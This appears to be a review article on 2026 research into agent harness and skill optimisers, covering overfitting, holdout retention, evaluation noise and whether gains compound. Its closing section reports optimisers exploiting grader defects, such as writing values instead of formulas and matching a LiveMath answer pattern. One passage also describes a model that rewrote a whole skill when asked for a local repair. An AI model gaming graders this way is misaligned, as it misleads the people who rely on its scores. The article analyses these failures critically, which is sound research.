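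Wang and colleagues conclude that harness evolution seems prone to severe overfitting, but they have stronger evidence that it didn't help much. Overfitting requires a gain on the training tasks, and they give no training scores for the split experiment. When they evolved the harness on all 89 tasks, its score on them rose by only 2.1 points. Five rounds may just not have improved the harness much.

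The edits are further evidence of this. Under harness evolution, the optimiser mostly added general rules, such as writing the required files early and copying fragile data before changing it. Harness scaling, which works on one task at a time, instead filled the prompt with facts about particular tasks, such as the exact version of a program to install.

The experiment also used a reduced form of AHE. Wang and colleagues switched off an agent that gathers material from outside sources, because they considered this retrieval rather than evolution. They ran five rounds instead of ten, and ran each task once per round instead of at least twice. A rerun with twice the budget and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a similar result (63.3% before evolution and 63.0% after). They did not run Meta-Harness.

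Lin and colleagues do not respond to the re-evaluation in the main text of their paper. The defence that Lee and colleagues gave in advance is relevant to it, because 45 training tasks give an optimiser less to learn from than 89, and 10 validation tasks are very few for choosing a harness. A search on all 89 might well have found a better harness. But with no tasks held out, nobody could tell how much of its score would carry over to new ones.

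### When adapting to the task is the aim

Wang and colleagues first published these experiments in July 2026 with two models. A later version adds GPT-5.4 mini and a set of games in which rewriting the harness clearly helped.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score for each completed level is the number of moves a human needs divided by the number the agent used, squared and capped slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets a quarter of the credit.

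The researchers started from a strong harness for such games, with its memory switched off, and allowed 2,000 moves per game. They compared a fixed harness, where the agent revised only its strategy, with one where the agent could also rewrite its memory, skills and tools as it played. Allowing these rewrites raised the average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Opus did better on 19 games and worse on 4, and Terra did better on 18 and worse on 6, which would rarely happen by chance.

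In one game, Terra misread the symbols on the screen. With memory alone, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it cleared all six levels in 256 moves. Memory alone accounted for less than half of the average gain with Opus and less than a third with Terra.

The budget was equal in moves but not in computation, because the agent could think and write tools without using up moves. On five longer games and simulations from another benchmark, EdgeBench, both versions had 12 hours per task. The gains there were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

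These results need no holdout set, because the claim concerns only the games that the agent played. Let r be 1 if an attempt passes and 0 if it fails. For n given tasks with K attempts each, the share solved is

S = (1/n) · Σ max(r₁, …, r_K), summed over the tasks.

This result describes performance on those tasks. If a user wants one workbook repaired and the repair is correct, it doesn't matter whether the method would work on another workbook.

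The grader must be right, and whoever has the task must have access to the feedback used in the search. Every player of a game can see which levels they have cleared, but a person who asks an agent to recover a damaged database seldom has a hidden test suite to confirm the recovery.

A claim of general improvement concerns a different quantity. If J(h) is the average success of a single attempt with harness h on new tasks of the same kind, the improvement from h to h′ is

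J(h′) − J(h).

S can rise while this difference is zero, as it does with parallel sampling, where h and h′ are the same harness. S can also rise while the difference is negative, if the new harness contains facts that help with the given tasks but mislead the agent elsewhere. The score of 77.5 therefore shows that Opus can build useful tools for a game while playing it. Showing that the tools make it a better player in general would require freezing them and testing them on other games.

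### Whether gains add up over several rounds

Developers who use these methods would keep optimising as new failures appear, so it matters whether a second round builds on the first. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested this with three optimisers on 22 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. Each optimiser improved an agent using 12 of the tasks. The agent was then tested on those 12 and the 10 new ones, and optimised again on all 22. Each optimiser had 200 rollouts per round. The researchers work at RELAI, which makes one of the optimisers, RELAI-VCL.

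The agent attempted every task twice. The table gives the number of successful attempts, worked out from the published percentages.

| Optimiser | 12 training tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, after round 1 | All 22, after round 1 | All 22, after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 24 of 44 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 30 of 44 | 26 of 44 |
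| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 32 of 44 | 34 of 44 |

Only the column for the 10 new tasks measures performance on unseen tasks. GEPA scored below the starting agent on these tasks. Its prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about individual training tasks, and GEPA apparently had no separate validation set. Meta-Harness did best on the new tasks, with one more successful attempt than RELAI-VCL. Its one accepted change made the harness handle commands and faulty tool calls more reliably. With 10 tasks, however, differences of three or four attempts could easily be luck.

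RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, a rule similar to GRASP's. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi conclude that gains accumulated only with this kind of control. But RELAI-VCL could also change more parts of the agent than its rivals could, and nobody tested it without the rule. Its second round added two successful attempts, on tasks it had already trained on. Showing that gains accumulate in general would require a third set of tasks that neither round had used.

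Meta-Harness lost four attempts in the second round. According to the researchers, every new candidate scored below the existing agent. A gate like SkillOpt's would have kept the existing agent.

Other work from 2026 reports mixed results. *Beneath the Surface* finds that as harnesses evolve, agents start to solve some tasks they previously failed and fail some they previously solved. *Agent Plasticity* reports that some agents made lasting gains on held-out interactions while others made almost none, and that gains often transferred only partly to more distant environments. The most favourable evidence comes from *Hyperagents*, which studies agents that can also rewrite their own method of improvement. Agents that had already improved themselves in other areas improved faster at grading olympiad mathematics than agents that started afresh, and ended with higher scores. The one with the highest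 validation score reached 0.640 on a separate test set (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720).

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets out conditions under which gains must add up. Suppose that before adopting change k, a team establishes that it improves the agent by at least Δₖ on users' tasks, and that the error probabilities of all these checks sum to at most β. Then, with probability at least 1 − β,

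J(A_K) − J(A₀) ≥ Σ Δₖ, summed over the adopted changes,

where A₀ is the starting agent and A_K is the agent after K rounds. Later changes may depend on earlier ones. The difficulty is in establishing a positive Δₖ at all. In the earlier example with PACE, accepting a 10-point improvement 80% of the time took roughly 200 validation tasks, more than twice as many as Terminal-Bench contains.

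## How six skill-learning methods did on unseen tasks

Developers usually choose their own benchmarks, models and splits to test an optimiser, which makes their reported gains hard to compare. Piao and colleagues ran six existing methods with the same model, agent and splits, and kept the holdout tasks locked until each method had chosen its final skill. They also propose their own method, GSO, so they have an interest in how the others perform.

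### Six methods on six benchmarks

The simplest method is a one-shot skill, which the model writes once and never revises. The other five rewrite a skill or prompt for up to 20 rounds. They include SkillOpt, GEPA and the first version of EvoSkill, which keeps the skills that score best on validation tasks. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes another, which proposes patches from many attempts in parallel and merges them into one skill.

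The fifth method is *SkillGen* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It pairs each failed attempt with the most similar successful one and has a model describe what the failed attempt left out. It then tests each candidate skill on separate validation tasks and subtracts the number of tasks the skill breaks from the number it fixes, compared with the agent without a skill. From the second round on, the model that writes the skill also receives advice based on these results, so the validation tasks serve partly as training data, as they do in RFDPO.

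The table shows holdout scores in percent. Piao and colleagues built RBioBench, in which agents write R programs for clinical-trial data (Clinical) or molecular biology data (Omics).

| Benchmark (holdout tasks) | No skill | One-shot | SkillGen | Trace2Skill | SkillOpt | EvoSkill | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (40) | 27.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| RBioBench Clinical (17) | 58.8 | 64.7 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 52.9 |
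| RBioBench Omics (23) | 43.5 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 43.5 | 30.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (40) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| HealthBench, clinicians' questions (40) | 23.9 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 30.1 |
| SciVisAgentBench, scientific images (20) | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.4 | 54.8 | 59.7 | 56.2 | 58.9 |

No method did best on all six benchmarks, and 10 of the 36 scores are below the score with no skill. On average, the one-shot skill gained 2.2 points. SkillGen, Trace2Skill, SkillOpt and EvoSkill gained between 1.6 and 3.3 points, and GEPA lost 2.9. Up to 20 rounds of rewriting therefore improved little, on average, on the skill the model wrote in one attempt.

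These averages are well below the developers' own results. Ma and colleagues report average holdout gains of 3.27 to 10.08 points for SkillGen across eight models, compared with 2.6 here. Yang and colleagues' SkillOpt nearly doubled GPT-5.5's score on SpreadsheetBench. Piao and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, both to attempt the tasks and to write the skills. A stronger model might write better skills. They also had only about 20 validation tasks per benchmark.

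The holdout sets are small too. If two versions' per-task results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points on SpreadsheetBench and 12 on RBioBench Clinical. Most differences in the table are smaller than these standard errors.

### Training gain, holdout gain and retention

Piao and colleagues measure how much of an improvement carries over by comparing two gains. If a_train(s) and a_holdout(s) are the agent's success rates with skill s, and ∅ stands for no skill, then

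training gain = a_train(s) − a_train(∅),

holdout gain = a_holdout(s) − a_holdout(∅),

retention = holdout gain − training gain.

For example, EvoSkill's final skill on SpreadsheetBench raised the agent's score from 42.5% to 60.0% on training tasks and from 27.5% to 30.0% on holdout tasks. The training gain is 17.5 points (seven more of the 40 tasks solved) and the holdout gain is 2.5 points (one more of 40), so the retention is −15.0.

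Half of the 30-point drop from 60.0% to 30.0% occurs even without a skill, because the holdout tasks are harder. On RBioBench Clinical, the holdout tasks are easier. SkillOpt's final skill scored 15.0% on the training tasks and 58.8% on the holdout tasks, but the agent also scored 58.8% on the holdout tasks with no skill, so the increase isn't evidence that the skill generalises.

Retention shows how far a skill's training gain exceeded its holdout gain. It does not measure how useful the skill is, because a user benefits from the holdout gain. SkillOpt's SpreadsheetBench skill has a retention of −12.5, yet it has the highest holdout score of the six.

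### How much of the gain carried over

Of the 36 skills, 21 improved on the training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on the holdout tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Retention ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points. On average, the 21 skills gained 8.4 points on training tasks and 4.5 on holdout tasks.

The five results that kept their full training gain on the holdout tasks did so narrowly. Four have a retention between 0.1 and 0.4 points, and three of those are on HealthBench. The fifth, EvoSkill on RBioBench Clinical, has a retention of +3.4 points because it solved one more task in each set, and one task is a larger share of the 17 holdout tasks than of the 40 training tasks.

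The average loss also comes partly from how the 21 skills were chosen. Picking skills with a positive training gain favours those whose training scores were lucky, and that luck doesn't carry over to unseen tasks. Among the other 15 skills, retention was positive as often as negative.

Skills that had improved on the training tasks kept about a third of their average gain on the holdout tasks in SpreadsheetBench, and more than 90% in HealthBench. This is surprising because the HealthBench holdout questions come from medical specialties absent from training, whereas the SpreadsheetBench training and holdout tasks involve the same kinds of operation. Piao and colleagues say that six benchmarks are too few to tell whether it matters how different the holdout tasks are from the training tasks.

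Of the ten skills that lowered the agent's holdout score compared with using no skill, eight had lowered its training score or left it unchanged, so a team could have seen the problem before running any holdout task. A rule that kept a skill only if the agent scored higher with it than without it on the validation tasks would have rejected six of the ten. But it would also have rejected a third of the skills that raised the holdout score, because 20 validation tasks are too few to detect small gains.

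### When a rule for some tasks becomes a rule for all

SkillOpt's second-round edit, which added general checks, raised the holdout score by 10 points (four tasks). Its ninth-round edit, which made a summary file compulsory, lowered the score by 5 points (two tasks).

Both edits apply to every task, but the first has the agent check whatever the current task requires, while the second commits it to one output that only some tasks need. Piao and colleagues found the same fault in other skills that carried over badly, including one that specified particular column names and an output file as if every workbook had them. They present these as examples and did not count how often the fault occurs. Changes of two or four tasks could also be due to chance.

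### What a judge can tell from the text

If the fault is visible in the text, a reviewer might catch it without running the agent. Piao and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol only the finished skills and had it score each one on five questions, such as whether the skill describes a reusable procedure and whether it specifies when its rules apply. They then compared every pair of skills on the same benchmark. In 108 of the 126 pairs (86%), the skill with the higher judge score also had the higher holdout score. Ten of the other 18 pairs had tied on the holdout tasks.

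Some of the pairs compare GSO with another method, and GSO had the highest holdout score on every benchmark. The judge also ranked GSO first on SpreadsheetBench, which accounts for 6 of the 13 pairs it ranked correctly there. The other 7 came from the 14 untied pairs among the six existing methods, where the judge did no better than chance.

On the other benchmarks, the judge ranked 95 of 96 untied pairs correctly. Even a judge that knew each skill's true success rate would probably have made more mistakes, because in 19 of those pairs the two skills' results differed by only one holdout task. The result needs repeating with new skills written after the judge's questions have been finalised.

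The judge did much worse on single edits. For 45 edits, it estimated the chances of repairing and of breaking a validation task, and the researchers compared these estimates with the change in holdout score. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.39 on SpreadsheetBench and about zero on RBioBench. Part of this failure is due to noise, which makes up most of the measured effect of one edit on 40 tasks. But the judge also predicted that both of the contrasting SkillOpt edits would do harm, so it would have rejected the better one if used as a gate.

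A constraint check that only reads the text is best limited to faults visible in the text, such as a copied answer, a hard-coded file name or a contradiction with another rule. Finding out whether an edit that looks acceptable improves the agent requires running the agent with that edit.

### Repairing failures without learning to avoid new ones

In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents learn from failed attempts. For each model, they selected tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent started with no stored experience, worked through these tasks, and could update its experience only after failing again. It never saw scores, correct answers or the grader's explanations.

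The experiments tested three methods across ten models and four environments: SkillOpt; ReasoningBank, which stores written lessons in a memory; and Evo-Harness, which compiles guidance into the harness. The holdout sets contained 134 household tasks, 100 customer-service tasks, 80 shopping tasks and 165 web-navigation tasks on four sites. After each update, the agent retried the tasks it was based on, and the recovery rate was the share of retries that succeeded.

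Agents recovered some failed tasks but seldom improved on new ones. On the web-navigation sites, recovery rates ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, while most holdout scores ended at or below their starting point. On the site modelled on Reddit, for instance, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered 11.1% of its failed tasks, but its holdout score fell from 55.6% to 48.1%, or from 15 tasks to 13. Among the exceptions, Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt raised its average shopping score from 21.6 to 32.2 out of 100. Extending the household experiment to 800 tasks did not produce lasting gains.

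Low recovery rates are weak evidence of repair. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of failing it four times in a row, and will still pass the next attempt 10% of the time without having learned anything. The finding that gains rarely carry over to new tasks doesn't depend on recovery rates.

Three annotators also compared the stored lessons with the attempts behind them. Depending on the model, method and environment, between 20% and 35% of the reviewed updates left out a necessary condition or were more certain than the evidence justified. In one example, agents on a shopping site had to go back before starting a new search, but the stored rule was to always go back from a results page, which ruled out opening a product. SkillOpt's ninth-round edit had the same fault. Between 25% and 53% of updates attributed the failure to the wrong cause.

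In five configurations, Zhao and colleagues kept only the stored lessons that people had verified as correct. Recovery improved slightly in all five, but in four the final holdout score was no higher than with no stored experience. The remaining lessons were true but tied to the steps and conditions of the original task, so a check for factual errors would not have removed them.

Learning from successful attempts raised holdout scores more than showing the agent the grader's verdicts or letting it investigate its failures further. This supports SkillGen's practice of comparing failures with successes. However, the successful attempts came from tasks the agent had solved three times in a row, so the advantage may come partly from learning on easier tasks.

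### Learning a guide for writing skills

Piao and colleagues' remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), keeps a guide, called a metaskill, across tasks. Its six parts cover how to read a task, choose tools, write a procedure, check the result, diagnose a failure and repair the output. For each task, the model uses the guide to write a new skill, which the agent uses once and discards. A skill can therefore name a column in one workbook without affecting the skill for the next.

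After a failure, the model finds the first step that went wrong and rewrites the one part of the guide that should have prevented it. GSO then runs the old and new guides on the same validation tasks. If R tasks go from fail to pass and B go from pass to fail, it accepts the edit only if

R − 2B > 0.

Piao and colleagues count each regression double, so an edit passes if it repairs three tasks and breaks one, but not if it repairs two and breaks one. They do this because a skill that starts failing tasks it used to solve hurts users more than a skill that stays the same.

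GSO's rule gives only moderate protection against luck, because a single repair with no regressions is enough for it to accept an edit. Suppose an edit makes a guide no better or worse, so that both versions have a 60% success rate, and their results on 20 validation tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The usual rule would accept this edit about 41% of the time and GSO's rule about 20%, compared with PACE's limit of 5%. GSO's rule would also accept fewer real improvements. It would accept a true 10-point improvement about half the time, compared with about three quarters under the usual rule.

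GSO had the best holdout score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 points on HealthBench and up to 22.5 on SWE-bench Verified. But it also did more work on each holdout task than the other methods. It made an extra model call to write the skill, checked the output and could retry once. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they compared whole methods, so the results don't show which part of GSO produced the gain.

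The training scores suggest that optimising the guide may not be the main reason for GSO's holdout gains. On five of the six benchmarks, GSO's holdout gain was 12 to 20 points larger than its training gain. On SciVisAgentBench, it scored 5 points lower than using no skill on the training tasks, but 11.7 points higher on the holdout tasks. A guide improved by studying training failures would normally help at least as much on the training tasks as on new ones. Running the original human-written guide unedited would show how much the optimisation added.

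### Limiting what each update can change

In *SkillEvoReg*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) keep the reusable skill and try to limit overfitting while the optimiser edits it. They first ran SkillOpt for eight epochs on SpreadsheetBench without early stopping. They scored the skill on 40 holdout tasks with familiar kinds of workbook and on 40 similar tasks with more complex workbooks, such as those with several linked sheets.

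| After epoch | Validation | Familiar workbooks | Complex workbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 63.3% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| 8 | 59.2% | 61.7% | 37.5% |

Between the fourth and eighth epochs, the validation score rose by 5 points while the score on complex workbooks fell by 9. This was a single run, and the fall could be chance, since 13 tasks got worse and 5 improved. Selecting by validation score would have kept the skill from the first epoch, which had the second-lowest score on complex workbooks of the eight. A validation set can only reveal failures on the kinds of task it contains. Over the eight epochs, the skill grew to 23.6 times its original length.

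SkillEvoReg adds three controls, modelled on ways of reducing overfitting in neural networks:

- It temporarily hides some of the skill's instructions while the optimiser writes an update, then restores them. This discourages updates that depend on the exact wording of the existing text.
- It measures how much an update adds to the skill's length and complexity. If the growth is excessive, a model may merge, rewrite or delete the new text and closely related passages.
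- It takes a training task that the old and new skills both pass and alters it to test an assumption in the update. If only the old skill passes the altered task, a model gets one chance to repair the new text.

An earlier failure shows why the second control needs a limit enforced by a program. A model asked to make a local repair had access to the whole skill and changed all 14 of its sections. Nobody tested the result before it replaced the old version, and accuracy fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. A program now determines which passages the model may change.

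Nie and colleagues tested SkillEvoReg with SkillOpt on three benchmarks. The table gives holdout scores for the version with the best validation score and for the version after eight epochs.

| Benchmark | Best on validation, SkillOpt | Best on validation, with SkillEvoReg | Last epoch, SkillOpt | Last epoch, with SkillEvoReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 54.8% | 58.5% | 47.0% | 59.3% |
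| SearchQA | 80.5% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| LiveMath | 34.8% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 30.2% |

The final skills were 61% to 77% shorter with SkillEvoReg, which is its clearest benefit. Its accuracy gains are small when a team chooses the version by validation score. In a separate test on libraries of several skills, a second pass through the training tasks lowered success on new tasks from 57 of 180 attempts to 53, while the same pass with SkillEvoReg raised it to 60.

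The loss on LiveMath shows a weakness in the benchmark. In 92 of the 217 holdout questions, the correct option states that another option is right but a stronger result can be proved. SkillOpt's skill included repeated advice to favour that option. SkillEvoReg merged the repeated advice, and 18 of the 21 correct answers it lost between its chosen version and its last were on those questions. Favouring that option raised holdout scores because the holdout set had the same answer pattern as the training set, but it would not help on ordinary mathematics problems.

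The 12-point lead in the last epoch on SpreadsheetBench is uncertain, because each method ran only once. Nie and colleagues restarted a SkillEvoReg run from the end of its sixth epoch, with the same skill, settings and order of tasks. One continuation ended at 59.3% and the other at 50.0%, a 9-point gap due to chance. Choosing each continuation's skill by its score on 100 validation tasks reduced the gap to about one point (58.5% against 57.3%), because the worse continuation had also lost about 10 points on validation.

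## What 1,030 repeated runs found about noise and grader shortcuts

When Nie and colleagues continued one optimisation run twice from the same point, the final scores differed by 9 points. Most papers on skill and prompt optimisers report a single run, so readers can't tell how much of a published lead is due to this variation. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured the variation by running seven existing methods a total of 1,030 times, with more than 2.1 million attempts at holdout tasks.

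Of the seven methods, four rewrite text (GEPA, SkillOpt-Lite, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank) and three rewrite the harness (Meta-Harness, AHE and HarnessLens). The experiments used six models and four benchmarks (SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA, ALFWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.1), although only the cheaper combinations used all six models. The researchers ran every method at least 8 times in each setting and scored each resulting artifact 8 or 16 times.

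Zeng and colleagues hypothesise that optimisers often stall because the scores are too noisy to identify the better artifacts that the optimisers write.

### Evaluation noise and run-to-run variation

Suppose a team scores one spreadsheet skill twice on the same tasks and gets 60% and 63%. The skill hasn't changed, so the difference is evaluation noise, which occurs because an agent can behave differently each time it attempts a task. If the team runs the whole optimiser again, it will get a different skill, and the two skills will probably differ in actual quality, which is called run-to-run variation.

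If σ is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise, and τ is the standard deviation of the artifacts' true quality across runs, the variance of a score from one run, scored once, is

Var(score) = σ² + τ².

Zeng and colleagues estimated σ² from repeated scores of the same artifact. To estimate τ², they averaged the M scores of each artifact, took the variance of these averages across runs, and subtracted σ²/M, the noise left in an average of M scores.

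On Terminal-Bench with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, SkillOpt-Lite had a σ of 3.9 points and a τ of 1.0, so a single reported score has a standard deviation of √(3.9² + 1.0²), or 4.0 points. GEPA had a similar σ of 3.6 but a τ of 6.0, so its standard deviation is 7.0 points. Across all settings, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3.

A team checking whether one finished skill beats the old one only has to account for σ, which it can reduce by scoring both skills several times. Comparing two optimisers also involves τ, because each run of an optimiser produces a new artifact.

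These estimates leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Every repeated score used the same holdout tasks, so σ measures only the agent's own randomness, and repeating runs does not show whether a result would hold on other tasks. On Terminal-Bench's 53 holdout tasks, σ was typically about 4 points. If the team instead drew 53 new tasks each time, and the agent solved 60% of all such tasks, the standard deviation would be 6.7 points.

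### How many runs a comparison needs

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers, including those on GEPA, SkillOpt and AHE, to see how large the differences between methods usually are. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over several optimisation runs.

To detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods, each method needs about

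N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

independent runs. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On Terminal-Bench, a single score typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. For the median margin of 3.4 points, this gives

N = 2 × 7.84 × 16.8 / 11.6 ≈ 23 runs per method.

The table shows the number of runs for the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the published margins. The last column assumes the team scores every artifact enough times that σ no longer matters.

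| Benchmark | 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, many scores per artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

If each method were run once and scored once, a comparison of the four text-based methods on Terminal-Bench would pick the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the other three benchmarks, the comparison would pick the best one between 51% and 73% of the time. But choosing the wrong method on Terminal-Bench would often make little difference to the score. GEPA, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank averaged between 71.9% and 73.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the agent scored 72.4% without any optimisation.

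Another comparison of skill optimisers, *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), found similar noise. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, seven of nine learned skills differed in score from the starting skill by less than the gap between the starting skill's best and worst runs. The other two, both on Terminal-Bench 2, scored 11.1 and 7.4 points below the starting skill. The increase in token use was easier to detect than any benefit. With eight of the nine learned skills, every run used more input tokens than any run with the starting skill.

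Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) ran a complete optimisation of skills for medical agents three times. Its method solved 8, 10 and 10 more of the 87 test tasks than a generic rewrite of the same skills, an average lead of 10.7 percentage points.

The calculation also applies to only one comparison in one setting, and leading in many settings is stronger evidence for a method. Yang and colleagues reported that SkillOpt was best or joint best in all 52 settings they tested. If all the methods were equally good, luck would almost never produce that result. A method could still lead everywhere for another reason, such as exploiting the graders more reliably than its competitors.

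### Better skills exist, but one attempt cannot identify them

Zeng and colleagues next tested whether optimisers write useful candidates at all. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 100 skills based on attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, and the researchers ran each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. With two hours allowed per attempt, the average skill solved 49.2%. Picking the best skill for each task afterwards gave an estimated 61.8%.

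Most of that increase is the winner's curse. In simulations where all 100 skills were equally good, the same procedure gave 58.4%. The remaining 3.4 points suggest that some skills really are better on some tasks. Under other assumptions about how much the skills can differ, this remainder ranged from 2.2 points, which chance could explain, to 6.4.

Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that solved 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average, but luck alone could produce a lead of that size. A score based on 160 attempts can have a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the best of 100 equally good skills would score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or up to about 10 points.

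The researchers tested selection on another 100 skills and 11 tasks. Each choice between skills was based on the results of their first attempts at a task and judged by the remaining attempts. Choosing by score picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. The rules that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA use, which were given two attempts instead of one, were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the attempts without knowing the outcome were right 45% to 49% of the time.

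The single-attempt rule accepted some skills as replacements for the starting agent, and an estimated 62.1% of these made the agent worse, compared with 30.5% of all skills in the set. But the 95% interval for the first figure runs from about 19% to 100%, so the rule may have filtered out some bad skills, made no difference or favoured bad skills.

These results are weaker evidence about ordinary validation than they appear, because the rules seem to have chosen a skill separately for each task. When a rule has only one pass or fail per skill, ties are common. Suppose one skill solves a task 60% of the time and another solves it 50% of the time. The better skill wins with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, the worse one wins with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, and they tie the other 50% of the time. If the rule breaks ties at random, it picks the better skill only 55% of the time, despite the 10-point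 difference. For smaller differences, a result near 50% is to be expected. A real gate combines results from many tasks, so it has more evidence for each choice.

### Gains that disappeared when the runs were scored again

Complete optimisation runs are a better test of real gates. Zeng and colleagues took 32 runs on Terminal-Bench, eight for each pairing of an optimiser (SkillOpt-Lite or GEPA) with one of two models. During each run, the loop scored each version once on 18 validation tasks. The researchers then rescored all 119 versions on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task.

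By the end of the runs, the recorded validation scores had risen by an average of 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. Re-scoring put the change between −3.2 and +0.4 points. The recorded gains were mostly luck in single attempts. Overfitting to the validation tasks can't explain the difference, because the tasks were the same both times.

A calculation gives about the same figure. Noise of 4 points on 53 tasks corresponds to about 7 points on 18 tasks. Each run produced just under four versions on average, and the best of four equally good versions scores about 1.03 standard deviations too high. A run in which nothing improved would therefore record a gain of about 7 points.

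To reduce the noise, Zeng and colleagues then averaged 16 validation scores for each candidate, instead of using one, in 16 new runs of SkillOpt-Lite. The average final score on holdout tasks rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. Averaging made lucky validation scores rare. With one score per candidate, an ordinary skill would sometimes get a lucky 80% and become the incumbent. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the run stalled within four rounds.

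This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because only the noise changes. However, using 16 times as many validation attempts raised the average by only 3 points. The best run was also 8.3 points above the average with less noise, compared with 3.4 points with more. That is hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that noisy selection makes separate runs diverge, although a single exceptional run could explain the larger gap.

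Making 16 attempts at each of 18 validation tasks takes 288 attempts per candidate. A team that had 288 different tasks could use the same compute to attempt each one once, which would reduce the noise and also test the skill in more situations.

A cheaper option is to measure how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. Zeng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's checking commands, such as running a test after an edit, would reveal an error if one occurred. This measure's noise variance was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass-or-fail result. But low noise doesn't make a measure useful for choosing skills. AHE reduced how often GPT-5.6 Luna tested its work after an edit by 18 points, with no detectable change in its success rate. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend such measures for diagnosis, not as a gate. An optimiser rewarded for them could tell the agent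 to run more tests, even trivial ones.

The evidence about individual candidates all comes from Terminal-Bench, where noise was highest, and the experiments with sets of 100 skills used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Programs with deterministic scores may behave differently. If an optimiser rewrites a deterministic program, such as a sorting routine, rerunning it on the same inputs gives the same result, so σ is zero. Zeng and colleagues note that optimising such programs has produced gains that build up steadily, and they leave open whether noise limits this too.

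### One sentence that reproduces most of a large gain

This noise is far too small to explain published gains of 20 to 40 points. Zeng and colleagues examined the sources of such gains on twelve benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 nano, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They tested the prompts released with GEPA on six benchmarks and the skills released with SkillOpt-Lite on three. For SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA and ALFWorld, they used artifacts from their own runs.

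A language model went through each artifact and marked instructions that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand and wrote the most likely one as a short rule. They then added only that rule to the agent's original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, the published evaluation rewarded a shortcut. SpreadsheetBench's grader, for example, did not recalculate formulas, so it treated any cell where the agent had written one as empty. Huang and colleagues found a related defect in version 2 of the benchmark. The rule that reproduced the gain was to write computed values instead of formulas. On AIME, the grader could read only a bare whole number. The version of OfficeQA released with SkillOpt-Lite omitted the official instruction to answer with a bare value, so a skill could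 gain points by restoring it.

The researchers then repaired the evaluations and scored the same artifacts again. They recalculated the workbooks, restored the missing instruction, and accepted correct answers with different wording if two language models agreed. The median gain on the eight benchmarks fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows the gains in points for GPT-5.6 Luna on the six benchmarks that SkillOpt also used and on two of GEPA's.

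| Benchmark | Full artifact, published evaluation | One sentence, published evaluation | Full artifact, repaired evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| LiveMath | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
| DocVQA | +14.1 | +15.5 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | +10.9 | +8.0 | no shortcut found |
| SearchQA | +9.1 | +6.4 | −0.1 |
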